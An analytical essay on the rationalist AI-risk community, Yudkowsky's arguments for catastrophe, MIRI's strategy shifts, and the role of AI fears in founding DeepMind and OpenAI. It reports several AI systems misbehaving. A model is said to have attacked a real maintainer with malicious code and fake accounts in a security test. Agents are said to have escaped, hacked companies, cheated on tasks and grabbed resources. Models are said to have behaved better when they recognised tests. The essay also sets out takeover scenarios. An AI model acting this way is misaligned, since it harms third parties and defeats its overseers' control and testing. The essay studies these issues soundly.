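# The Yudkowsky-Associated AI Risk Community and the Charge That It Endangered AI Labs

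## Who the community is and what it is accused of

The rationalist community formed in the 2000s around the blog posts of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and AI theorist. Its members try to reason better, mostly by using probability theory and research on cognitive bias, and many think artificial intelligence is the most important thing to reason about. They worry above all about superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly every mental task, because they think it could kill everyone.

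The community is small, but people who took its arguments seriously went on to found, fund, staff and help govern several of the companies that now build the most capable AI models (the "labs", among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind). Others decided that nobody should build such systems and began campaigning against those companies. Critics blame the community for damage done by both groups. Defenders reply that it gave the world its main early warning about a dangerous technology, and that other people did the harm. Any verdict depends a good deal on who counts as part of "the community", because the people critics group together disagree with one another, sometimes about whether the labs should exist at all.

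### From the Singularity Institute to LessWrong

In 2000 Yudkowsky founded his first institution, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, with money from Brian and Sabine Atkins. Its purpose was to speed up the development of AI, roughly the opposite of what he is now known for. Then he began to worry that future systems might become superintelligent and dangerous. By the time the institute started operating in Silicon Valley in 2005, it had turned to identifying and managing risks that most scientists in the field ignored. From 2006 it ran the Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI, at first with Stanford University and with funding from the investor Peter Thiel. It was a modest operation, and in 2011 its offices were four apartments in downtown Berkeley. At the end of 2012 it sold its name and the conference, and in January 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence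 Research Institute, or MIRI.

Yudkowsky built his readership by blogging. Between 2006 and 2009 he wrote a long series of essays on how to think, now known as the Sequences, many of them for Overcoming Bias, a blog that started in 2006. In 2009 he created LessWrong, a website where readers could also post and argue, and it became the movement's centre. From 2010 to 2015 he published a Harry Potter fan novel whose hero applies the scientific method to magic, and in a 2013 survey a quarter of LessWrong's users said they had found the site through it. The Center for Applied Rationality, founded in 2012, turned the essays' techniques into courses. The worry about AI came before the teaching of rationality, which helps to explain why a movement about clear thinking has always focused on AI.

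Larger sums came with effective altruism (EA), a separate movement that took its name in 2011 and tries to do the most good per dollar or hour. A growing number of effective altruists came to believe that if AI might kill everyone, even slightly lowering that chance would be an excellent use of money. Yudkowsky had supplied much of the argument. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which makes grants from the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, recommended about $2.1 million for MIRI in 2019 and another $7.7 million in 2020, each over two years. Vitalik Buterin, who co-created the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave MIRI several million dollars' worth of it in 2021. The wider movement has directed far more, hundreds of millions of dollars, to other companies, research labs and think tanks.

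### Four groups that critics often merge

Rationalists, the group closest to Yudkowsky, are roughly the people who read and write on LessWrong and on Astral Codex Ten, the successor to the popular blog Slate Star Codex. Many have technical backgrounds, and the densest cluster is in the San Francisco Bay Area. The group has no membership list, and members argue about who belongs. Some who have drifted away call themselves "post-rationalists" or "rationalist-adjacent". The movement's institutions depend on donors, who have mostly been technology founders such as Thiel, Buterin, Moskovitz and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn.

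Effective altruists owe Yudkowsky much less. The philosophers who shaped their movement, Peter Singer, Toby Ord and William MacAskill, came to it through questions about charity and poverty, and its big funders still divide their money between people alive now and people yet to be born. What many effective altruists took from the rationalists was the concern about AI. Moskovitz has been the main funder. Sam Bankman-Fried was also a major one for a short time, until his cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt in 2022. The movement has its own strategy for reducing the danger, which is to work from inside by joining, funding or governing labs to make them safer. In *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an episode of the philosophy podcast Overthink, the social scientist described the job boards of 80,000 Hours, an EA careers organisation, which have listed posts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft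 and the UK government as ways to reduce that danger. Ahmed also kept meeting people in EA-branded clothing who said they weren't really effective altruists and just liked the community, so the movement's members are also hard to count.

AI safety researchers now far outnumber either movement's inner circle, and they are the hardest group to define. The philosophical paper *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) sets out the obvious definition, that the field consists of projects that aim to prevent or reduce harms from AI systems. By that definition, someone who studies biased hiring software is a safety researcher. But the paper presents evidence that members of the AI safety community often talk and act as if the field were narrower. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace that narrower field to Yudkowsky and to the philosopher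 Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought its concerns to a wide audience. A later paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, turned those concerns into engineering questions, such as how to stop a system from gaming its own measure of success.

AI safety research has grown quickly since then. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) sorted 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences and found that the share on safety rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. Labs employ many safety researchers, and philanthropies and governments pay for others; Ahmed mentions grant pools of around $20 million at the US National Science Foundation. Yudkowsky is an intellectual predecessor to most of these researchers but does not employ them, and many work for companies he would like to stop.

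The protest groups want to stop the labs. The best known is PauseAI, whose American branch Holly Elmore founded. It campaigns from outside the labs to persuade the public and governments to restrain or halt them. The protest groups' funding contrasts sharply with that of the other groups. Ahmed stressed in about 2024 that the people who want to "stop it all" are not particularly well funded. They share Yudkowsky's conclusion, and MIRI moved in their direction in 2023, when it put public communication and policy ahead of research and began to argue for an international halt. But they do not all belong to one circle. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes a wide gap between AI safety insiders and members of the public who simply dislike AI. After one attack, which PauseAI unequivocally condemned, the insiders rebuked the attacker while some of the anti-AI public celebrated.

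MIRI doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories. It is a rationalist institution that took effective altruist money, did safety research for two decades, and now campaigns. Anyone who views the whole scene through MIRI will see one community, while someone who starts from a safety team inside a lab will probably see several.

### What outsiders found

Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton argue in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (*First Monday*, 2024) that overlapping circles interested in effective altruism, the long-term future and extinction have merged into a single "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge. To support this, they analysed four areas of the community's work: online forums and career advice, forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive, research papers, and prize competitions.

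The paper opens with an imagined student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, and finds forums where people debate how to do the most good. She takes a job at a company that builds language models, and in the evenings she reads safety papers on the same forums. The community has given her a reading list and a career, and it also hosts the research she uses to judge whether that career does any good. Silva and Oduro, drawing on the study, describe an insular community that grew up mainly outside universities, with its own terminology and sources, and with overlapping funding networks.

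Ahmed has given more detail in interviews. The team began in 2022 by looking at who was receiving money from Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund. Ahmed told Justin Hendrix on the podcast *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (2024) that some recipients were computer science professors who used the money to take a term off from teaching and thought of it as just another grant. On the forums, the team saw people advise one another to play down a project's links to EA. Much of the research there was not peer reviewed, and people built on each other's posts very quickly because they felt the matter was urgent. Ahmed also found most of the people she interviewed "very earnest", which is evidence against the idea that the talk of doom is a cynical pose.

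This is good evidence about how the ideas spread, but it can't show whether they are true, and Ahmed, who has spoken of the "manufactured urgency" of AI safety, is not a neutral observer. Insularity is also found in AI ethics, the rival field that concentrates on present harms such as discrimination. Roytburg and Miller examined 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field or the other. Safety researchers collaborated within their field 73.5% of the time and ethics researchers 68.2% of the time, a fairly small difference. About half of the researchers with two or more papers in the sample had written work that matched keywords from both fields, so the fields are less separate than the 83.1% figure suggests.

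The worry about weak outside checking has somewhat better support, though only from a tiny sample. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) coded ten papers on alignment, the work of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend. None cited an independent replication, an audit or an outside test of its central claim, though nine seriously discussed their own limitations. One person did the coding, and there was no comparison group from the rest of AI research, so I treat the result as only a hint. Still, it fits Ahmed's description of a field whose members are candid with one another but seldom have outsiders check their work.

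### Gebru and Torres on where the ideas came from

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres make a much more hostile argument in a paper from the same issue of *First Monday*. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for a bundle of overlapping ideologies: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The first four are, roughly, hopes for enhanced humans, posthuman minds, superhuman machines and life among the stars. Longtermism holds that how our actions affect the far future matters enormously. Gebru's research institute, DAIR, summarizes the paper on its page *The TESCREAL Bundle*. According to this summary, the paper argues that the drive to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most tasks, has its moral roots in twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. It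 also argues that the old discriminatory attitudes survive in the movement to build AGI, and that talk of "safety" helps the builders escape accountability.

Torres, who spent ten years inside the movement, made two further arguments in the Hendrix interview. The first was that the profit motive explains why Google and Microsoft invest in AI, but not why anyone founded DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic. Torres's explanation was that the founders already believed superintelligence would be the pivotal event in history. The second was that in this literature an "existential catastrophe" includes any outcome in which humanity fails to reach its grand posthuman future, and "humanity" includes whatever beings come after us. By those definitions, our own species could disappear without human extinction having occurred. People who agree that extinction should be prevented may therefore be agreeing to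 more than they realize.

The fullest reply comes from Ozy Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*. Brennan grants that Silicon Valley's arguments about AI rest on shared assumptions that outsiders miss: that human minds are not unique, that the future will get strange soon, and that AI will do much to shape it. But Brennan argues that people can share these assumptions without sharing an ideology. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research indefinitely, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks sick children will die if it is delayed, yet the TESCREAL label covers both. Many effective altruists fear AI but don't want to become posthuman. Torres concedes part of this, since the paper says that many people at the labs reject these visions or don't know how close their own views are to them.

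I think Brennan's better point is that the disagreement is really about facts. Whether someone puts AI ahead of climate change depends on whether they think AI might cause extinction within thirty years, and neither position requires a theory about trillions of future people. The origins of the ideas have little bearing on that question. Brennan adds that Torres also supports a moratorium on AI research, which makes it awkward to treat Yudkowsky's demand for one as a symptom of the ideology.

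Silva and Oduro tried to measure one part of the critique, the claim that the safety movement leaves out whole groups of people. Of the 2,182 safety papers in their sample, eight mentioned race and none named Black communities. The gap is real, but their method produces some of it. They defined ethics papers as those about harms such as discrimination, defined safety papers as those about misalignment, misuse and catastrophe, and put each paper in only one class. A paper mainly about racial bias would therefore have counted as ethics, whoever wrote it. Still, the research now getting the attention contains little about discrimination, whatever one thinks about eugenics.

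### The three charges

In this critique, the argument about causes matters most for judging the community's record because it can be checked against events. It is one of three distinct accusations, which are hard to reconcile because one blames the community for helping to create the labs and another blames it for nearly destroying one.

**The community destabilised labs it helped to govern.** The main case is OpenAI in November 2023, when the directors of the charity that controlled the company fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. This charge is mostly against effective altruists and the strategy of working inside labs. It holds only if the directors acted on the community's ideas, and not just on a complaint that any board might have about a chief executive.

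**The community sped up AI.** Torres told Hendrix that Yudkowsky had "an integral role" in getting DeepMind and OpenAI started, and that Altman has credited him with inspiring many people to work on AGI. It is fairly easy to show that the influence existed, but the charge also requires that the labs would have come later, or been less capable, without it. Torres said that without these ideologies we almost certainly would not be talking about AGI now, which is a very strong claim that nobody can test by rerunning history.

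One charge is that the community exposed labs to political or physical attack by telling the public that their work may kill everyone. An official may use that warning against a company, and a frightened person may decide to act alone. Transformer suggests that the attack PauseAI condemned may have been a foreseeable result of how the community raised the alarm. This charge is aimed mainly at the protest groups and MIRI, the people furthest from the labs' leadership. But foreseeing that someone might misuse a warning is very different from inciting them, and the warning might also be correct.

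## Why the community expects disaster, and how its strategy changed

Whether the warning is correct depends on an argument that Yudkowsky has been refining for more than twenty years. His most detailed version is a 2022 essay, *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, which MIRI publishes on its website. He later co-wrote two simpler versions, *The Problem* with Bensinger and colleagues (2025) at MIRI, and the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with MIRI's president, Nate Soares.

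Yudkowsky thinks a safe superintelligence is possible. If we had a textbook from a hundred years in the future, he thinks we could probably build one in six months. He would settle for a powerful and useful system that had a less than even chance of killing more than a billion people. But he doesn't believe present methods will achieve even that before someone builds a dangerous superintelligence. Five claims lead him to this conclusion.

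### Intelligence does not guarantee good goals

Yudkowsky starts from what he calls orthogonality, the idea that intelligence is skill at finding means and can in principle serve any simple goal. His usual example is an AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Such an AI might be superb at physics, but that would not make it kinder.

Discovering a moral truth is different from caring about it, though some philosophers would object that if there are moral truths, a sufficiently intelligent mind should discover them and act on them. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute had given the model internet access and switched off its cyber safeguards. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's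 incident* (2026) describes the institute's later replays of the scenario. Telling the model that the target was a real, uninvolved person did not lower the rate of attacks, although the same model, asked separately, often said that attacking would be harmful. A superintelligence might be different, but this model's moral knowledge did not control its behaviour.

A more practical objection is that orthogonality is only a claim about what is possible, and engineers don't pick goals at random. Yudkowsky can accept this, because his argument at this point requires only that AIs are not automatically nice, so somebody has to make them nice.

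### Most goals reward gaining power and staying switched on

Almost any goal is easier to reach with more money, more computing power and more freedom to act, and a machine can't reach its goal after someone has switched it off. AI theorists call this instrumental convergence. The paperclip AI doesn't hate people, but their bodies contain atoms that it could turn into paperclips. It also has a reason to seem friendly until it is sure that people can't stop it.

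MIRI tried for years, without success, to describe mathematically an agent that would let people shut it down but wouldn't try to cause the shutdown itself. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky compares the task to teaching a system that has already learned arithmetic that, as a special exception, 222 + 222 = 555. The exception might hold on the training examples, but he expects it to break on new problems.

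This reasoning applies to a machine that pursues one goal without limit, but a chatbot that answers a question and stops has little use for a power station. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of the book for Lawfare, explains why Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI to move from chatbots to systems that pursue goals. A chess program defends its queen because that helps it win, and in this ordinary sense it "wants" to win. Training a system to succeed at long, difficult tasks should produce more of this kind of wanting, and companies are trying to build such systems because customers will pay for them.

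Events in 2026 support this part of the argument fairly well. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) describes how agents at OpenAI got loose on the internet and in July began hacking other companies. Swarms of them coordinated to cheat on tasks and to acquire resources and internet access. The three writers are advocates with a book to defend, but OpenAI has acknowledged the hacking. The agents seem to have sought resources as a means to other goals, as the theory predicts.

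The evidence on survival is harder to interpret. The agents investigated their own mortality, yet some acted self-sacrificially. The theory predicts that an agent will protect its goal, and protect itself only as far as the goal requires, so self-sacrifice doesn't refute it. But a theory that can accommodate both self-preservation and self-sacrifice is hard to test.

### Training may not install the intended goal

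Yudkowsky argues that nobody knows how to give an AI system a particular goal, such as human welfare, that might lead it to use its power well. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the system's outputs score well, and many different internal goals could produce the same scores. Developers can't tell which goal the system has by reading the numbers.

His main evidence is human evolution. Natural selection rewarded our ancestors only for passing on their genes, yet it produced people who like ice cream and use contraception. We pursue various things that used to go along with passing on genes, rather than that goal itself, and the difference became large only when technology gave us new options.

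He also has a theoretical reason to expect trouble. Training can correct a system's false beliefs because they lead to failed predictions, but no such failure exposes a goal that matches the intended one in every test and differs elsewhere. In unfamiliar situations, a system should therefore keep its skills more reliably than its good behaviour. Human feedback adds another problem, because the people scoring outputs make predictable mistakes and a system can earn high scores by deceiving them. Training a system against a detector of bad thoughts helps only partly, since it also rewards bad thoughts that the detector misses.

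Kraus thinks the comparison with evolution is weak because no engineer supervised natural selection, paused it, devised clever tests and made changes. Evolution also didn't have to produce useful products that complied with the law. Yudkowsky defends the comparison in *AGI Ruin* by arguing that natural selection is the only process we have seen produce general intelligence, and that alignment failed late, when humans were already close to being dangerous. He is right that this deserves attention, but it is only one case, and the differences Kraus lists are the ones that might matter.

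The UK institute's replays show why the dispute is hard to settle by experiment. Newer Claude models attacked less often than Mythos 5, which is some evidence that developers can reduce bad behaviour. But the newer models' outputs also stated more often that they were being tested. Some of the improvement may therefore come from models behaving better in situations they identified as tests, and counting attacks can't distinguish this from a general reduction in bad behaviour.

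### A superintelligence would win a conflict

Yudkowsky has a standard story about how a hostile superintelligence could kill everyone. It gets onto the internet, emails DNA sequences to a company that makes proteins to order, and persuades or bribes somebody to mix the results in a beaker. The mixture forms a tiny factory that makes self-copying machines the size of bacteria. These spread through the air and strike everyone at once. He presents this as the minimum such a system could do, and expects a real one to think of something better. Critics once objected that even a superintelligence couldn't work out how proteins fold, but he says he has heard this less since the AI system AlphaFold 2 came out.

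Bensinger and colleagues support the claim with the example of the game of Go. Within about a year, programs went from never beating the weakest human professionals to never losing to the strongest. But unlike the physical world, Go has fixed rules, and programs can practice it freely.

Kraus's central objection is that intelligence isn't the same as power. Inventing new weapons requires experiments, which take time. People could also block each step of a hypothetical takeover by guarding the files that contain a model, tightening security at biology labs, or using cheap AI models to watch the expensive ones. By the time a superintelligence exists, there may be billions of other capable AI agents, some of which might oppose it.

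Yudkowsky expects those agents to side with one another. In his view, sufficiently advanced AIs could inspect each other's code and make binding bargains that leave humans out. The swarms of 2026 did coordinate, debating among themselves and choosing leaders, but without inspecting code in the way he imagines. Several swarms formed and vanished one after another over the summer. Their coordination makes it harder to assume that AIs will keep each other in check, but it is weak evidence about whether a group of AIs could defeat humanity.

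### The first failure could be the last

Engineers usually learn from failures, but in *AGI Ruin* Yudkowsky says that most of the danger comes from having to get alignment right on the "first critical try", the first time someone runs a system that could kill everyone if its goals were wrong. He thinks people would solve the problem within a hundred years if they had unlimited retries.

Yudkowsky also thinks time is limited, because he expects five other developers to be able to destroy the world two years after the leading one can. A careful developer therefore can't prevent disaster just by building a harmless AI, since someone else will build a dangerous one. It would have to use its AI for what he calls a pivotal act, one big enough to stop everyone else. His example is destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips on which AI runs. He says he doesn't advocate this and chose it because it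 slightly exaggerates the power required. Any AI powerful enough to carry out such an act would also be dangerous.

Kraus points out that Yudkowsky and Soares never make clear why there should be a clean break between AIs weak enough to study safely and the first one that could kill us. If abilities grow in small steps, each generation might help researchers make the next one safe. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that tests on an AI that can't kill you happen under different conditions from running one that can, as if engineers had tested a Mars probe only on Earth. This is a fair warning about any large jump in ability, but it has less force if progress is gradual.

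Kraus also doubts that society would move toward disaster without noticing, a claim that can be roughly checked against the book's own story. Its fictional AI, Sable, can solve the Riemann hypothesis, long the most famous open problem in mathematics. At that point in the story there is no meaningful regulation, Sable's makers do no real safety testing, and nobody suspects AI when cyberattacks occur. The real world was more alert when researchers proved the hypothesis with AI in November 2026. By then a government institute had been testing models and publishing their failures, and the public had heard about rogue agents. Yet OpenAI's agents had started breaking loose in May, the company said little until the end of July, and according to Yudkowsky and colleagues its first announcements made the problem look much smaller than it was.

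### How certain the conclusion is

Because the conclusion depends on all five claims, modest doubts about each one have a large combined effect. Kraus reports that Yudkowsky told the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose that he had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI. If the five claims are equally probable, each judged on the assumption that the earlier ones are true, each would need a probability of 99.9% to reach that figure, since 0.999 to the fifth power is about 0.995. At 90% each, the result is 59%, and at 80% it is 33%. This calculation is crude because it leaves out the chance that nobody builds a superintelligence, which would lower the answer, and other routes to catastrophe, which would raise it.

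Yudkowsky's certainty is much easier to attack than his worry. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who work on AI and whose critics tell them they will destroy the world, complain that a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* ought to be full of evidence. Their complaint has some force against an estimate of 99.5%. But a 33% risk would still be appalling, and so would the risks Geoffrey Hinton describes. Hinton, one of the most cited scientists in the field, has suggested telling governments that there is a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity within twenty years. In April 2024 he said he thought the risk was more than 50%.

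*Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, *Fortune*, October 2026) reports that Soares, one of MIRI's leaders, has stopped saving for retirement because he thinks it more likely than not that humanity has less than ten years left.

### From building superintelligence to studying it

MIRI originally aimed to speed up AI because it assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. According to MIRI's (2024) strategy update, Yudkowsky gave up that assumption when he first looked into how to make an AI friendly, and the institute changed course around 2003. He still wanted someone to build a superintelligence, but the task was now to work out how to make a beneficial one before anyone built one that wasn't.

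That required people, so from about 2006 to 2012 the institute mainly tried to create communities interested in existential risk and in solving problems well. The rationalist community was one of them.

In 2013 the focus moved to mathematical work that MIRI called "agent foundations", which included the search for an agent that would accept being shut down. In this hopeful period, Yudkowsky (2015) finished his Harry Potter novel and used *Author's Note 119* to ask readers who were competent mathematicians to get in touch. He also mentioned that Elon Musk had recently promised another charity, the Future of Life Institute, $10 million for research on making AI turn out well. From 2017 MIRI put most of its effort into new research projects that involved more engineering.

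The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's funding grew as Soares and Yudkowsky lost confidence in its research push. By July 2022 the institute had received over $14.7 million from Open Philanthropy, according to the EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* page. More than half of that came from the 2020 grant. In December 2020 Soares wrote that the research push had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to continue making it their main work.

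### Death with dignity

For the next two years MIRI looked for a better plan and didn't find one. On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky published an essay announcing that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". Kraus recounts that the essay was ostensibly an April Fool's joke but opened by calling survival unattainable. A colleague later explained, with Yudkowsky's and Soares's approval, that the title and one answer near the end were jokes and that the despair was sincere. Despair wasn't an official doctrine, though, and in a small survey about a year earlier, the five MIRI researchers who replied had put the risk from AI at between 66% and 98%.

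Despite its gloom, the essay gave a rule for choosing what to do. Yudkowsky measured dignity by the logarithm of humanity's odds of survival, where the odds are the chance of surviving divided by the chance of not surviving, so every doubling of the odds is worth the same. Raising the chance of survival from 1% to 2% adds about as much dignity as raising it from 50% to 67%. Someone who thought the situation nearly hopeless would still have a reason to do careful work, and could stop asking whether it was likely to save the world.

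He also said that dignity ruled out lying to keep others calm and running through the streets wailing. It ruled out gambling on desperate schemes too, he said, because people who reason that we are all dead anyway tend to choose plans that do harm. His example was robbing a bank to give money to the poor, and he argued that anyone who traced all the consequences would see why it was a bad idea.

Many people who shared his fears disliked the message. Ladish, in *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, was willing to suppose that humanity was probably doomed and that people should maximize the log odds, but he found the framing depressing and likely to make him less effective. (In card games, your "outs" are the cards that could still win you the game.) Others wanted to know what to do. *AGI Ruin*, from the same year, explained the despair but offered little of a plan. It said that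 a billion dollars spent on AI safety research would mostly produce noise.

### The turn to politics

The strategy changed again because MIRI found, after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, that the public and politicians took the danger more seriously than it had expected. Yudkowsky's March 2023 article in *Time*, which called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs, was the magazine's most visited page for a week. Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer opened a Senate forum by asking those present for their probability of doom.

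GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more capable than some at MIRI had expected. In a poll of most of its researchers in autumn 2023, the median forecast was that AGI would arrive in nine years, though one researcher said fifty-two. If technical work needed decades, there probably wasn't enough time to finish it.

That is why MIRI turned to policy and communication and began asking for an international halt. Failing that, it wanted governments to build an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical means to shut down a dangerous project, or the whole field, if they later decided to. MIRI wrote in the update that such efforts seemed very unlikely to save humanity, but that every other plan looked worse. In its plan for reaching the public, it reasoned that public demand makes regulation more likely because elected politicians want to please voters. By late 2025 MIRI described itself as having two teams,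 one for communication and one for governance.

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky wrote that we can't just decide not to build AGI, because the chips are everywhere and the methods keep improving. He allowed one exception, a complete worldwide halt to progress in both hardware and software, but in 2022 he treated it as too remote to plan around. A year later, MIRI was asking for something close to it. Public opinion had moved somewhat in that direction, but the larger reason was probably that he and Soares had run out of alternatives.

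One staff member, Lisa Thiergart, dissented in a footnote to the update. She agreed that a push on policy could help in the short term, but thought MIRI was better suited to research and wanted it to produce technical evidence for regulators. She expected influencing decision-makers at the labs and building a scientific consensus to do more good than hoping for major regulation within one to three years.

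### The hopeful view, and what to do about a lab

Thiergart's position is close to the one common among EA funders and the safety teams inside labs. People in this more hopeful camp take the danger seriously. In 2023 the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. But people in this camp think researchers can solve alignment while companies build AI, because researchers can study the real failures of each new model and use it as a better research assistant.

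The plan starts with an AI that a lab can trust with research projects lasting about a year. The lab would set many copies to work on aligning the next model, which would then help with the one after, so no one would have to align a superintelligence directly. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI clever enough to find the answers would be too dangerous to trust, and that humans can't tell which proposed solutions are right. Kraus calls the claim about humans rather bold, and it is, because people often recognise a good solution that they couldn't have found. But a wrong solution to alignment might look good until it is too late, in which case that ability wouldn't help.

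Much of the disagreement is about whether AIs about as capable as a good human researcher will deceive the people they work for. The hopeful plan has a decent chance of getting started if they mostly don't, but if they do, the labs will be relying on research from the systems they are trying to check.

The two views lead to opposite advice about a lab that is more careful than its rivals. If alignment can be solved along the way, that lab should be in front, and it makes sense to fund it, work there or sit on its board. Yudkowsky thinks that if the careful labs held back, a careless one would destroy the world a year or so later (his example in 2022 was Facebook's AI research group), and that if they don't hold back, they will build the dangerous AI themselves. In his view, only a halt that covers every lab would help. The two camps were closer before MIRI lost hope in technical solutions,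 because a careful leader with a working alignment method might have used its AI to stop the others. Without such a method, pessimists no longer see much value in a lab being careful or first.

In "Death with Dignity", Yudkowsky imagined a warning inside DeepMind. A researcher finds signs that a new model may be planning to deceive its operators, and the managers ask what they should do. Nobody knows a fix, the evidence isn't certain and competitors are close behind, so the project continues. He thought having the warning would still be more dignified than having none. Someone with the hopeful view would conclude from the same scene that the managers needed a board able and willing to overrule them.

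## How fear of AI helped to found the labs

Before they had anything to sell, the founders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all thought that advanced AI might be catastrophic. Each group concluded that it should build the technology itself, because someone was going to build it and the others might be careless. Fear of AI clearly influenced all three companies, but it is harder to show that it also made powerful systems arrive sooner.

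### DeepMind and Peter Thiel

In 2010 hardly anyone with money took AGI seriously. Demis Hassabis, a 34-year-old neuroscientist in Britain, wanted to build it with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman. All three DeepMind founders had some connection to Yudkowsky, who introduced Hassabis to Peter Thiel, according to *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), a *New York Times* history based on interviews with more than eighty people. Hassabis, once the world's second-best chess player under fourteen, knew Thiel loved chess and spent a year preparing for the meeting. They talked at a cocktail party in Thiel's San Francisco town house. Thiel and his venture capital firm soon agreed to invest £1.4 million, then about $2.25 million, which made him DeepMind's first major investor.

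Thiel already knew Yudkowsky's circle through the Singularity Summit, which he helped to fund. The New Atlantis covered the 2009 conference, where the two men sat on the same panel. Thiel said there that once he learned about the Singularity, the idea that machine intelligence will rapidly surpass our own, it was natural to get on board and "save the world". LittleSis, an online database of ties between powerful people, lists the conference, not the party, as the place where Hassabis met Thiel. The two accounts could both be right if the party was for the conference's guests.

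The community therefore gave DeepMind an introduction, and an investor who already found the idea exciting, but it didn't supply all of the ambition. Legg told TIME that he was working as a software engineer when he read *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, by the futurist Ray Kurzweil, and afterward put a 50% chance on human-level machine intelligence by 2028. He took the forecast seriously enough to start a PhD in 2003, with a thesis called "Machine Super Intelligence", and he met Hassabis at University College London in 2009. Legg would probably have tried to build AGI even without LessWrong.

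It is less clear whether he would have found the money. Thiel was comfortable with DeepMind in 2010 partly because it was a contrarian bet, according to a LessWrong *Book review* of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 book about the company. By late 2012 Thiel had stopped investing because AI had become too expensive and too mainstream. The introduction mattered most in the roughly two years between, when few other investors would have considered the company and a good AI team still needed an unconventional backer.

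Fear also helped DeepMind to raise money after Thiel invested. About two years after the party, Hassabis had lunch with Elon Musk at SpaceX's headquarters. Musk explained that he wanted to colonise Mars to escape dangers on Earth, and Hassabis replied that the plan would work as long as superintelligent machines didn't follow. Musk hadn't thought of that, and he soon invested in DeepMind to be closer to the technology. Jaan Tallinn, whose fund joined the second and third funding rounds, ended up with about 1% of DeepMind.

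Thiel later changed sides. Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is Someone Like This AI Doomer* reports on a September 2025 lecture in which he said the Antichrist of this century would be a Luddite who wanted to stop all science, someone like the climate activist Greta Thunberg or Yudkowsky.

### OpenAI and the fear of Google

Hassabis had always told his staff that DeepMind would stay independent, because he thought independence was the best way to keep its technology from becoming dangerous. He gave up on this when the price of talent rose. Google and Facebook both wanted to buy the company, and the founders required a ban on military use of its technology and an independent board of technologists and ethicists to oversee any AGI. Facebook offered the founders more money but refused these conditions, so they sold DeepMind to Google, the company Musk trusted least, for $650 million.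 Concern about AI thus helped to decide who owned the leading lab.

Musk's distrust was personal. Metz and colleagues describe how he argued with Larry Page, then Google's chief executive, at Musk's 44th birthday party in July 2015. Page looked forward to a world in which many kinds of intelligence competed and the best won. Musk said that the machines would then destroy humanity, and Page called him a "specieist" for favouring humans over digital life. A few weeks later Musk had dinner with several researchers and Sam Altman, who ran the startup incubator Y Combinator. The dinner led to OpenAI, which launched as a nonprofit at the end of the year.

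By then both men had taken up the community's central worry. In August 2014 Musk recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on Twitter and said that AI might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Altman recommended the same book on his blog in February 2015, in a post that called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. The people he thanked for reading drafts included Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic; Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy; and Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director. But in an email to Musk that May, Altman wrote that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first.

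The founders and the people who had alarmed them disagreed about what to fear most. OpenAI's launch announcement treated monopoly as the main danger and promised to make AI "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". Scott Alexander, who wrote the rationalist blog Slate Star Codex, replied almost at once in *Should AI Be Open*, which the Future of Life Institute republished. He imagined a new atomic bomb that anyone could build from Model T Ford parts, and that would blow up half the planet if the builder made a small mistake. In his story, the elites send instructions to every household so that no country can monopolise the bomb, and within a week both hemispheres are gone. Sharing a technology is a sensible way to stop the wrong people from controlling it, but it makes things worse if nobody can control it.

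Yudkowsky made the same objection with much more anger. He had seen Musk attend a conference on AI risk and hoped that powerful people were finally paying attention. When the result was OpenAI, he wept alone over the choice he thought humanity had made. He recalled this on a podcast quoted in *Open AI Dangerous Technology* (2023), a repost of a press article. He called the company very nearly the worst possible response. His technical reason was that any AI safe enough to be useful would depend on careful limits, which anyone with a copy could remove.

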